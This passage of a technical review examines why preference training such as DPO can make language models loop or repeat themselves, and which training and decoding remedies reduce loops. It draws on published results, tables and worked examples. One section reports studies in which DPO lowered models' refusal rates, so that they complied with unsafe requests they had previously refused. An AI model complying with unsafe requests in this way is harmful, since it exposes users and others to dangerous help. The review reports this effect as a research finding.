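Yang and colleagues also noticed that the DPO model tended to write longer and less meaningful answers. Those answers could have included repetition, but they did not measure it. DPO-Shift won a separate comparison in which the judge had a reference answer and favoured responses close to it. That criterion suits DPO-Shift, which is designed to keep such answers likely.

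### Limiting how far training goes

DPO always rewards a wider gap between the answers. Fisch and colleagues instead set a target for the gap. They first train a separate reward model to score each answer, and their distillation loss then trains the language model until the gap equals the difference between the two scores divided by $\beta$. With scores of 3 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 20, and the loss rises if the gap grows beyond that.

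This limits the gap but does not stop the probabilities of both answers from falling, since the loss still depends only on the difference between them. Fisch and colleagues therefore also tested a term that penalises the model for making the reference model's likely outputs unlikely. They call this pessimistic because it guards against errors in the reward model. In their simplified analysis, which assumes that the reference model wrote the answers, the term amounts to adding SFT on both answers to DPO. It should discourage new loops, but it would also preserve any loops the reference model already tended to write.

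Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of forum posts, using preference data deliberately skewed towards short or long answers. When the data favoured short summaries, distillation gave better results than DPO according to the reward model they used as a judge, and distillation from several reward models did especially well. Adding the pessimistic term to ordinary DPO did not help as much as distillation. On ordinary helpfulness data, distillation from several reward models beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. They report no loop rates.

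*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO derives its loss from a penalty called the KL divergence, one of a family called f-divergences. Earlier work used only convex functions to define the penalty. Pipano and colleagues prove that some nonconvex functions also lead to a usable loss, and derive a condition that a function must meet to resist displacement. They do not show that meeting this condition is enough.

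SquaredPO replaces DPO's $\beta$ with $\beta e^{-s(y)}$ for each answer, where $s(y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 3, its coefficient becomes about 20 times as large, which strengthens the pressure to restore that log-probability. The new coefficient also makes the loss flatten out much sooner. With $\beta = 0.01$, the loss is almost zero once the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 5, even if the chosen answer's doesn't change. DPO would need a gap of about 740 between the two changes to reach the same loss.

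One study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries and, after one, two and four passes through the data, compared its output with the untrained model's. It also tested χPO, an earlier loss that uses a different f-divergence. The table gives win rates against the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
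| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the untrained model. It may have been stable mainly because its training signal weakened before the model had changed much. The chosen answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues did not count repetitive summaries, so the fall in DPO's win rate to 34.7% could reflect loops or any other bad output.

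For DPO, stopping after one pass through the data worked as well as changing the loss. A drop in a chosen answer's probability after the first pass also gave an early warning of displacement. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers that had become less likely by then kept losing probability in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Early stopping is still a compromise, because displacement affects pairs of similar answers sooner in Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model.

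Lowering the learning rate often has a similar effect to stopping early. If collapse depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, as in Li and colleagues' runs, halving the rate would only double the number of steps before collapse. A lower rate would therefore help only if training ended before then. Those runs used a ranking loss, and the pattern may not apply to DPO, whose gradient shrinks sooner.

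### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes each training update by moving the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computing the gradient there, and applying that gradient to the original weights. Training then tends towards solutions where small changes in the weights do not affect the loss much. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, move only the last layer's weights this way, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time.

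They analyse the effect in Ren and Sutherland's simplified model of squeezing. Where a plain step of size $s$ against token $y$ changes the logits by $s\,u$, with $u_i = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$, a small SAM step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta z = s\,(u - r H u), \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

where $r$ is the strength of the correction and $H$ describes how the probabilities respond to a change in the logits.

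For the same four tokens, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a step of size 1 against the last one raises the logits of the other three by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09 without SAM. With SAM at $r = 1$, they rise by 0.58, 0.27 and 0.13. The top token's probability then ends at 0.77 instead of 0.80, and the alternatives keep more of theirs. An $r$ of 1 makes the effect easy to see, but the correction is probably much smaller in practice, since Luo and colleagues got their best win rates when SAM moved the weights by only $10^{-4}$.

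They also tested the prediction in GPT-2 and in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With SAM, the chosen answers were more likely than under plain DPO, the rejected answers lost probability more slowly, and the model's most confident response stopped gaining probability. These are the most direct measurements of a remedy reducing the sharpening that might contribute to loops, but they do not show whether SAM also preserves escape mass once a phrase has begun to repeat.

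The Pythia model's win rate against its SFT version rose from 84.2% to 89.6% on summaries and from 70.5% to 72.3% on dialogue. The summaries were generated with greedy decoding, under which loops are most common, so fewer loops could explain part of the larger gain on summaries. But against the human-preferred answers, the win rate rose more on dialogue than on summaries, and Luo and colleagues report no loop counts for either task.

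### Supervised fine-tuning on both answers

Ren and Sutherland changed the stage before DPO by running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. They then ran DPO as usual. The extra training makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO pushes them down, which should weaken the squeeze.

The measurements matched this prediction. When DPO began, the total log-probability of the model's top choices dropped sharply, whereas it rose in the ordinary run of SFT followed by DPO. It then rose, but more slowly than in the ordinary run, and the other tracked answers also lost probability more slowly.

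To compare the quality of their answers, two models received two epochs of SFT, each by a different method, and then identical DPO training. Before DPO, the model trained on both answers was slightly worse, with a win rate of about 47% according to both ChatGPT and Claude 3. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3. Two epochs later, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

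These win rates don't measure looping, because the comparison excluded degenerate replies. This variant did, however, produce fewer of them than ordinary DPO. The method also has a risk that Ren and Sutherland did not test. If some of the rejected answers are repetitive, SFT would teach the model to repeat itself, and DPO would then have to undo that.

### On-policy pairs

On-policy pairs should weaken squeezing for the same reason, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this partly explains why on-policy training often works better. It also avoids the extra SFT, but the developer must generate and label new answers as the model changes.

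On-policy sampling weakens one cause of lost probability but can strengthen another. Two answers from the same model are often very similar, and similar answers cause more displacement when training pushes them apart.

Developers can pick answers that differ more by drawing from a larger set of samples. For mathematics and coding, *Every FLOP Counts* describes choosing prompts that the model answered correctly in only some attempts, for example 20% to 60%. The team then paired the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also paired the best and worst samples, but repetition still rose. Among these works, only this one directly counted repetition for on-policy DPO, and its result suggests that on-policy sampling alone does not prevent it.

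### Removing similar pairs

*Unintentional Unalignment* proposes a score for finding the pairs that cause the most displacement. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen answer, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle a, b\rangle - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the chosen and rejected answers more similarly. With $a = (3,1)$ for the chosen answer, an identical rejected answer scores 0, and one with $b = (0,2)$ scores −8. A rejected answer with $b = (6,2)$, a vector in the same direction as $a$ but twice as long, scores 10. Long rejected answers thus tend to score highly, so for filtering the paper replaces the sums with averages.

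The researchers tested the original score by using it to sort the pairs in UltraFeedback, then training models on five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model, training on a higher-scoring subset lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring subset raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not identify the harmful pairs.

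They then tested the score on a task where displacement does obvious harm. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model generated two answers to each request, and a judge model labelled refusals as preferable. When both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs DPO trained them to prefer one refusal over another.

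DPO reduced refusals on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% in the Llama model and from 80.5% to 54.8% in the Gemma model. Refusals lost probability, and the models complied with requests they had previously refused. Using on-policy pairs, sampled from the model itself, did not prevent this loss of probability.

Adding a likelihood term to the loss stopped the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising the refusal rate above its starting point, which less training alone cannot explain. The filter also changed what the model learned from the data, since most of the pairs it removed contained two refusals or two compliant answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.

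Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma, training for one epoch and filtering out half the pairs instead of 95%.

| Training | Refusals on training requests | Refusals on test requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO on filtered pairs with SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

In this run, DPO lowered refusals on the training requests by 3.5 percentage points, compared with almost 26 in the original experiment, so the harm depends heavily on the training settings. The test percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 requests, so the drop there is a single refusal. Filtering and SAM together added about 11 refusals on that set, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

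Neither experiment counted loops. A looping answer might have counted as a failure to refuse, but the examples in *Unintentional Unalignment* show models complying with the request. Displaced probability can evidently go to fluent, harmful answers, so filtering may be worthwhile even if it does not reduce loops.

Filtering by CHES could remove pairs meant to reduce loops. Developers who train a model against its own loops often pair a good answer with one that begins the same way and then repeats itself to the length limit. The original score would probably mark such a pair for removal because the rejected answer is long and resembles the chosen one. The length-adjusted version should do so less often, but a rejected answer that keeps repeating part of the chosen one could still score highly.

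## Trials of training a model against its own loops

Developers can also use preference fine-tuning to reduce loops by making looping outputs the rejected answers. They can keep the ordinary DPO loss and change only the data. Trials of this approach usually count loops before and after training, and in most trials the loop rate fell by more than half. Most of the counts come from the people who built the model or the method.

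### Whole looping answers

The company Dharma-AI trained small models to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. When such a model loops on one page, it slows the other pages that share its processor. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used DPO to reduce these loops.

One team had four of its SFT models transcribe each of 23,726 pages. Together with the reference transcription, this gave five answers and ten possible pairs per page. A larger model scored the answers for completeness, accuracy and format, and the team used the scores to narrow the 237,260 possible pairs to 49,170. Wherever possible, the team kept looping transcriptions as rejected answers, but it does not report how many pairs contained one.

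They then tested five models on 496 other pages. They counted a page as a loop if the model's output reached the length limit and contained repeated passages.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Looping pages, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% | 5 to 2 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% | 8 to 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 8 to 5 |
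| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 16 to 7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% | 80 to 20 |

The largest relative cut, 87.6% for the Nanonets model, comes from a drop of seven pages. Gemma's drop is far too large to be chance. The other four models looped on 37 pages in total after SFT and 15 after DPO. That combined drop is also unlikely to be chance, though none of the four is very convincing by itself. The company released compressed versions of the olmOCR and Nanonets models as DharmaOCR Full and DharmaOCR Lite. Their loop rates of 0.40% and 0.20% are two pages and one page. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for the uncompressed olmOCR model after DPO is 0.60%, one page more than for the compressed version.

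In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SFT raised the number of looping pages from 3 to 16, and DPO then lowered it only to 7. This was also the only model whose transcription score fell noticeably after DPO, from 0.819 to 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other models' scores changed by at most 0.014.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 post about its own small reasoning model, gives the model's loop rates at successive stages of training. The rate was 15.7% after midtraining (a stage before SFT) and 15.0% after SFT. DPO then lowered it to 4.3%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which penalized repeated sequences early on, lowered it to 0.4%.

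For DPO, Liquid AI generated six answers to each prompt from the SFT model, five with sampling and one with greedy decoding. A language model scored them, and the best became the chosen answer. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever its score; otherwise, the worst answer was rejected. Including a greedy answer makes it more likely that at least one of the six loops. If the training prompts caused loops about as often as the test prompts, between 15% and 62% of the pairs would have included a loop, depending on how much the loops were concentrated on the same prompts.

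An older trial used far fewer pairs. Kutalev and Markoff collected about 40,000 pairs of looping and normal answers from an archive of their models' outputs, following a method that DeepSeek had described earlier in 2024. For each model, they kept only pairs whose answers both had a perplexity typical of that model's writing. This left about 7,000 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter one. Loops would usually pass this filter because repetition makes their tokens very predictable, so the filter probably excluded pairs mainly because of their normal answers.

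The trials tested the models on prompts that tended to cause loops. "Repetitions" are answers with many repeated strings, and "cycles" are answers that repeat until the model runs out of context.

| Model | Repetitions, SFT to DPO | Cycles, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 11.7% to 3.55% | 2.19% to 0.42% |
| 29 billion | 20.43% to 8.71% | 9.41% to 2.42% |

The larger model still looped until it reached its context limit in one of every 40 answers. The prompts were difficult, so the rate in ordinary use was presumably lower, but the training had not removed the tendency to loop.

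### Artificial loops

Developers can write the loops used as rejected answers themselves instead of collecting them from a model. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* describes a system that explains banking software and had three recurring failures. It repeated similar business rules, listed the same function call over and over, or kept closing the same kind of block in the code for a diagram. For each failure, the developers made new examples that caused the same problem, then paired a correct output with rejected versions in which one line appeared 2, 4, 8 or 16 times in a row.

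After DPO on these pairs, the repetition rate fell from 13–30% to 0% for business rules, from 60% to 2% for function calls and from 45% to 0% for diagrams. The tests used only 30, 25 and 28 cases respectively, and the paper does not explain the 2% for function calls, which would be half a case. Before any training, the rate for business rules varied between 13% and 30% across runs. Even so, the drops on the other two tasks are too large for chance to explain.

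The developers also trained separate models on each number of repeats. The table gives the repetition rate after training.

| Repeats in the rejected answer | Business rules | Function calls | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Longer loops worked slightly better, but the differences are too small to trust with so few test cases. Even loops of two repeats, which show the model only how repetition begins, cut the rate for function calls from 60% to 8%.

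The function-call pairs also isolate looping best of the three. In the published example, the two answers start with the same list, and the rejected one then keeps repeating one entry. In the business-rule example, the rejected answer also explains many steps that the chosen answer leaves out, so training on this pair could teach the model to give less detail as well as to avoid loops.

### Training only the token where a loop begins

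Choosing a different token at one point might prevent a loop, even in an answer that runs to thousands of tokens. Liquid AI's Antidoom method, published in July 2026, is based on this idea. The developers first run the model at low temperature on prompts likely to cause loops. In each looping output, they mark the first token of the first repeat as rejected. They then take the model's most likely alternatives at that point, discard very short tokens and stray symbols, and keep up to 20 as chosen tokens.

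Suppose a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider the angle" and then starts the same sentence again. The second "Wait" becomes the rejected token, and the chosen tokens might include "If", "Since" and "Then". The training example ends at that token, so the model never trains on the rest of the loop.

A few common words start many of the loops. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" started 11% of them, and "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together started another 13%. These words are often useful, so suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse. The developers therefore rebalance the data so that a few words do not dominate it.

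Antidoom trains on these examples with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had designed to suppress overused phrases. Let $r$ be the rejected token, $C$ the set of chosen tokens and $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ the lead of chosen token $c$ over the rejected one, measured in logits. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c\in C} w_c \log\!\big(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c\in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\Big)\Big)$$

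Here $m$ is the target lead of the chosen token over the rejected one. With $m = 2$, the chosen token has full weight when it trails, half weight when it leads by 1, and zero weight when it leads by 2, so training then stops pushing it.

Two further terms keep the model close to its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\!\big(|z_j - z_j^{\mathrm{ref}}|-\tau,\,0\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(z_j - z_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)^2$$

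$T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. The logits of tokens in $T$ can change by up to $\tau$ without penalty, while any change to the logits of tokens in $N$ incurs one. The penalties apply to logits because probabilities must sum to one. If training lowers the probability of "Wait", the probabilities of unrelated words rise automatically, and a penalty on probabilities would needlessly discourage those increases.

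After this training, the loop rate of the early LFM2.5-2.6B model on difficult reasoning prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another developer, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Both models' test scores also rose. Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in loops, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming.

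The developers stop early, typically once the chosen tokens are more likely than the rejected ones in 35% of the examples. The rejected token can therefore still be more likely in most of them, yet the loop rate usually falls from 20–30% to 1–2%. Liquid AI does not explain this. One possible reason is that a loop continues only if the model keeps picking the repeated tokens, so changing a minority of those choices may be enough to break it. The training may also carry over to later tokens in the loop.

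Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can reveal loops that start with other tokens, so the developers sometimes collect new examples from the trained model and train again.

Sam Paech, the lead author of *Antislop*, also wrote Liquid AI's post, so neither source is an independent test of FTPO. *Jais 3* provides better evidence because its developers did not invent the method. Loops became much rarer in their six models when they used it.

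### The same pairs under different losses

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same single-token pairs. They wanted to stop Gemma 3 12B from using phrases that appear far more often in its stories than in human writing. Whenever the model wrote a phrase from a list of these, they went back to the phrase's first token, marked it as rejected and took other likely tokens as chosen.

With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases, FTPO reduced use of the listed phrases by 83% to 92%, and a language model rated the resulting writing within 1% of the original. DPO reduced their use by 80% to 82%, but the rating fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100. DPO also reduced the variety of the vocabulary and did especially poorly on long stories, which Paech and colleagues chose partly because they expose repetition. The researchers did not count loops. They mention severe repetition in the damaged output,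 but this may refer to a cruder method in the same test, which banned tokens outright.

One reason for the damage may be that DPO keeps pushing for too long when each answer is a single token. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting used in the comparison, DPO still pushes with about three quarters of its original strength after the rejected token has become 148 times less likely relative to the chosen one. FTPO stops pushing once a chosen token leads the rejected one by a fixed margin. The two methods also differ in how many chosen tokens they use and how they treat the rest of the vocabulary, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

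Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on actual loops. Their method, RePAIR, starts with looping outputs from a pruned Llama model. They cut each output just before the first repeat and have the original, unpruned model continue from there. The looping continuation is the rejected answer and the new one is the chosen answer. The loss for each pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; m + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}\big)$$

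where $\ell^{+}$ and $\ell^{-}$ are the average negative log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected continuations. When the chosen continuation is ahead by the margin $m$, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the model.

The pruned model was trained with either RePAIR or DPO on the same pairs, then tested for repetition in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. Without either method, 9.7% of four-token sequences were repeats. DPO lowered this to 6.5% and RePAIR to 5.5%. For six-token sequences, the rate fell from 6.6% to 3.5% with DPO and 3.0% with RePAIR. RePAIR also made the model slightly worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 23.1 to 23.7, compared with 23.3 for DPO.

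Lee and colleagues attribute RePAIR's advantage to guidance at the point where a loop begins. This can't be the full explanation if DPO used the same pairs, because its answers then started at that point too, and RePAIR averages its loss over the whole continuation. RePAIR's margin and its averaging over length could also matter. The paper's DPO formula uses the teacher, apparently the unpruned Llama, as the reference model, whereas DPO normally uses a copy of the trained model from before training. The comparison shows that both losses can reduce repetition, but it is weak evidence that RePAIR is better than standard DPO.

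In Li and colleagues' experiments, a loss that ranked answers by their average log-probability made models collapse into repetition. RePAIR also ranks answers this way, but it reduced repetition. It may have done so because its rejected answers are loops, or because its loss stops pushing at a fixed point.

### Older penalties on repetition

Before preference fine-tuning became common, researchers trained models against repetition without pairs. In unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, the model learns from ordinary text but pays a penalty for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared. Despite the similar name, this differs from the unlikelihood baseline that produced runs of "when" in the original DPO work. At each position, the loss is

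$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next token and $C_t$ contains all the earlier tokens except $x_t$.

The unlikelihood penalty uses $\log(1-p)$, while the unlikelihood baseline and DPO push down $\log p$. The difference is large inside a loop. Suppose the model continues a loop with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves it. In the simplified model behind the squeezing effect, one step of size 1 against $\log p$ lowers that probability only to 0.945, while a step of the same size with the unlikelihood penalty lowers it to 0.74. The penalty also barely affects tokens that are already unlikely, so it should cause little squeezing. Its weakness is that it applies to every earlier word, including names and articles that the text needs again.

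Xu and colleagues compared this method with their own, DITTO, which trains on artificial text in which one sentence repeats until the model's input is full. For the $l$-th token of the $n$-th copy, the loss is

$$-\log\Big(1-\big|\,p_{n,l}-\lambda\,p_{n-1,l}\,\big|\Big)$$

where $p_{n,l}$ is the token's probability and training treats the previous copy's probability, $p_{n-1,l}$, as fixed. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when each copy is half as probable as the one before. If a token has probability 0.8 in one copy, the targets for the next three are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Half of the training consists of ordinary text, so that the model can still learn to repeat a name when it needs to.

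In greedy output from a model trained on Wikipedia text, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats. Unlikelihood training lowered this to 28.3% and DITTO to 22.0%. A stronger version of unlikelihood training, which also penalises repeats in the model's own continuations, lowered it to 7.6%, but the text often had little to do with the prompt. Human judges preferred DITTO's output to that version's in 65% of comparisons. DITTO also reversed self-reinforcement, which unlikelihood training left in place.

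The older methods have been less reliable in newer models. Lee and colleagues added each method to the distillation of three pruned Llama models. The table shows CREP, the share of outputs dominated by one repeated pattern.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 7.3% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| With unlikelihood | 5.4% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
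| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Unlikelihood training increased loops in two of the three models. Lee and colleagues point out that a model penalized for repeating earlier tokens learns what to avoid, but not how to continue. The same objection applies to DITTO, though it reduced loops in two models. Only RePAIR, their own method, reduced loops in all three. It was also the only one of these methods that included examples of good continuations from the point where a loop began.

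### Why one loss can both cause and cure loops

DPO on ordinary pairs may make loops harder to leave, while DPO that uses the model's own looping answers as the rejected ones clearly reduces loops. A plausible explanation is that the model was more likely to write the looping answers than the ordinary rejected ones. Many tokens in an off-policy rejected answer are already improbable, and lowering their probability further mostly strengthens the model's top choice. A model's own loop consists largely of its top choices, so lowering their probability makes the alternatives more likely and increases escape mass. This is an inference from the theory, although Cardoso and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. None of these groups tested it by measuring escape mass before and after DPO.

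The squeezing formula implies that training a model against its own loops acts mostly at the start of a loop, before each token is nearly certain. This is consistent with the success of Antidoom, which trains only on the start, and with the large effect of rejected answers that contain just two repeats.

The rest of a long loop could still matter when the model samples its output. Suppose a rejected answer ends in 1,000 looping tokens, each with probability 0.999. If training lowers each to 0.95, the answer's log-probability falls by about 50, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the pair's DPO gradient nearly vanishes. In sampled output, the chance of staying in the loop for 100 tokens would fall from 90% to 0.6%. Greedy output would not change, because the looping token would still rank first. Loops in Qwen3.5-4B nearly disappeared under greedy decoding, so Antidoom must have changed some of the model's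 top choices.

The artificial loops may fit the explanation even though the model did not write them, because self-reinforcement makes almost any passage likely once it has appeared a few times, even a string of random words. It may therefore matter more that the rejected answer is repetitive than that the model wrote it. Most of the Dharma-AI models were also trained partly on loops from other models, and their loop rates still fell.

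The results for DharmaOCR give little support to the simpler explanation that a model learns from these pairs to stop sooner, because the looping answer is usually much longer than the good one. For four of the five models, the time per page after DPO stayed within roughly 7% of what it had been before. Their transcriptions would have become much less accurate overall if the models had stopped partway down the page, and they did not. The explanation also seems less likely for Antidoom, which trains at points in the middle of an answer, where the end-of-text token is rarely a likely choice.

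Preference training with on-policy pairs does not always reduce repetition. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, repetition rose after DPO even though the chosen answers were never highly repetitive. Fewer than 1% of the SFT model's outputs were repetitive, so few of the pairs can have contained a loop, and the model must have learned mostly from other differences between the answers. Liquid AI's small reasoning model looped in 15% of its answers before DPO, so far more loops were available for its training.

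Training against a loop can also replace it with another, if the probability taken from the looping token moves to a token that leads to a new loop. Suppose a token that continues a loop has probability 0.70, and the alternatives have 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. In the simplified model of squeezing, two steps of size 1 against the looping token lower it to 0.44 and raise the most likely alternative to 0.41. After five steps, the looping token is at 0.02 and the alternative is at 0.90. Because the looping token is now unlikely, further steps against it squeeze probability into the new top choice.

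This could explain why too much training creates new loops, and it is a good reason to stop early or use a loss with a fixed margin. It does not fully explain the new loops that appear with Antidoom, whose loss already has a margin and limits changes to most other tokens at the position it trains. Those loops may start in other contexts, where the weight changes also affect the model's output but the loss has no examples to constrain the probabilities.

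## Decoding settings: how far they cause loops and how far they stop them

Changing the decoder is much quicker than retraining a model, and it can stop loops at once. It reveals less about what caused them.

### The most probable text

The best-known demonstration that decoding matters is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave the openings of web pages to GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, and let it write up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method and counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. One method, beam search, keeps several partial outputs at each step and ranks them by total probability.

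| Method | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

All the methods used the same model, so the differences between them come from the decoder. But greedy decoding produced repetitive text only because the model gave that text high probability. The greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human text, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 0.67 and 0.08. Plain sampling produced the least repetition, but its text was often incoherent.

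Holtzman and colleagues argued that the most predictable text is not natural, because people avoid stating the obvious. They also argued that larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to solve the problem. But *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that later chat models largely avoid loops even under greedy decoding, because of advances in training, while open reasoning models still have trouble.

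### Output that never ends

A decoder can produce endless text even when the model gives it zero probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this for greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling (which keeps a fixed number of tokens) and nucleus sampling in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*.

If the end-of-text token always has a probability of at least 0.001, the chance that plain sampling continues past 10,000 tokens is at most 0.005%, and the chance of continuing approaches zero as the output grows. But a decoder that considers only the top-ranked tokens will never end the output if the end-of-text token never ranks high enough to be considered.

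For the proof, Welleck and colleagues built a small network that always ranks the end token last, so any decoder that discards even the lowest-ranked token at each step runs forever. This shows only that such a model can exist, so they also measured trained models. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 37.9% of its greedy continuations reached the limit of 500 tokens. In an older type of network, 12.4% of greedy outputs reached 1,500 tokens, compared with 1.4% for beam search with two candidates and 0.25% with four.

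Keeping the end token among the candidates at every step guarantees that the output will end, but the model can still repeat itself until then. Researchers also built a version of GPT-2 in which the end token's probability rises with every token. All its greedy outputs ended before the length limit, though its perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. A smaller model with the same change repeated "of the Order" many times, then finished its sentence and stopped.

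Nucleus sampling can magnify the effect of training that makes the end token less likely, as DPO did in Lai and colleagues' dialogue models. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.12 and one other token has the remaining 0.88. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both. If training lowers the end token to 0.04, the other token rises to 0.96 and reaches the threshold alone. Sampling then excludes the end token, and the chance of stopping at that step falls from 12% to zero.

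### Penalties on repeated tokens

Many decoders can lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The repetition penalty comes from *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a language model with controllable style. It divides the logits of earlier tokens by a number $\theta$, and about 1.2 worked well with greedy decoding. Dividing a negative logit would make a token more likely, so the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies negative logits instead:

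$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v/\theta & \text{if } z_v > 0 \\ \theta z_v & \text{if } z_v < 0 \end{cases}$$

This applies only to tokens that have already appeared. The frequency and presence penalties subtract from the logit:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha_f\, c_v - \alpha_p\,\mathbf{1}[c_v > 0]$$

Here $c_v$ is the number of times token $v$ has appeared in the output. The frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ grows with each appearance, while the presence penalty $\alpha_p$ applies once. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for reducing repetition somewhat, and up to 2 for suppressing it strongly, though this noticeably lowers quality.

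Suppose a loop token has a probability of 0.98, and a single alternative that has not yet appeared has 0.02. The loop token's logit is then higher by $\ln 49$, or about 3.89. The table shows what is needed for greedy decoding to choose the alternative.

| Penalty | Needed for the alternative to win |
|---|---|
| Presence penalty | Above 3.89 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.3 | 13 earlier appearances of the loop token |
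| Repetition penalty, loop token's logit is 10 | Above 1.64 |
| Repetition penalty, loop token's logit is 20 | Above 1.24 |
| Repetition penalty, loop token's logit is 30 | Above 1.15 |

A presence penalty of 2 would not be enough. The repetition penalty's effect depends on the logits' absolute values, which can differ between models that assign the same probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A setting that breaks loops in one model may therefore do nothing in another. These figures are also optimistic. If self-reinforcement raises the loop token's probability to 0.999, the frequency penalty needs 24 appearances of that token to overcome it. If the alternative token has already appeared, the presence penalty lowers both tokens' logits equally and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

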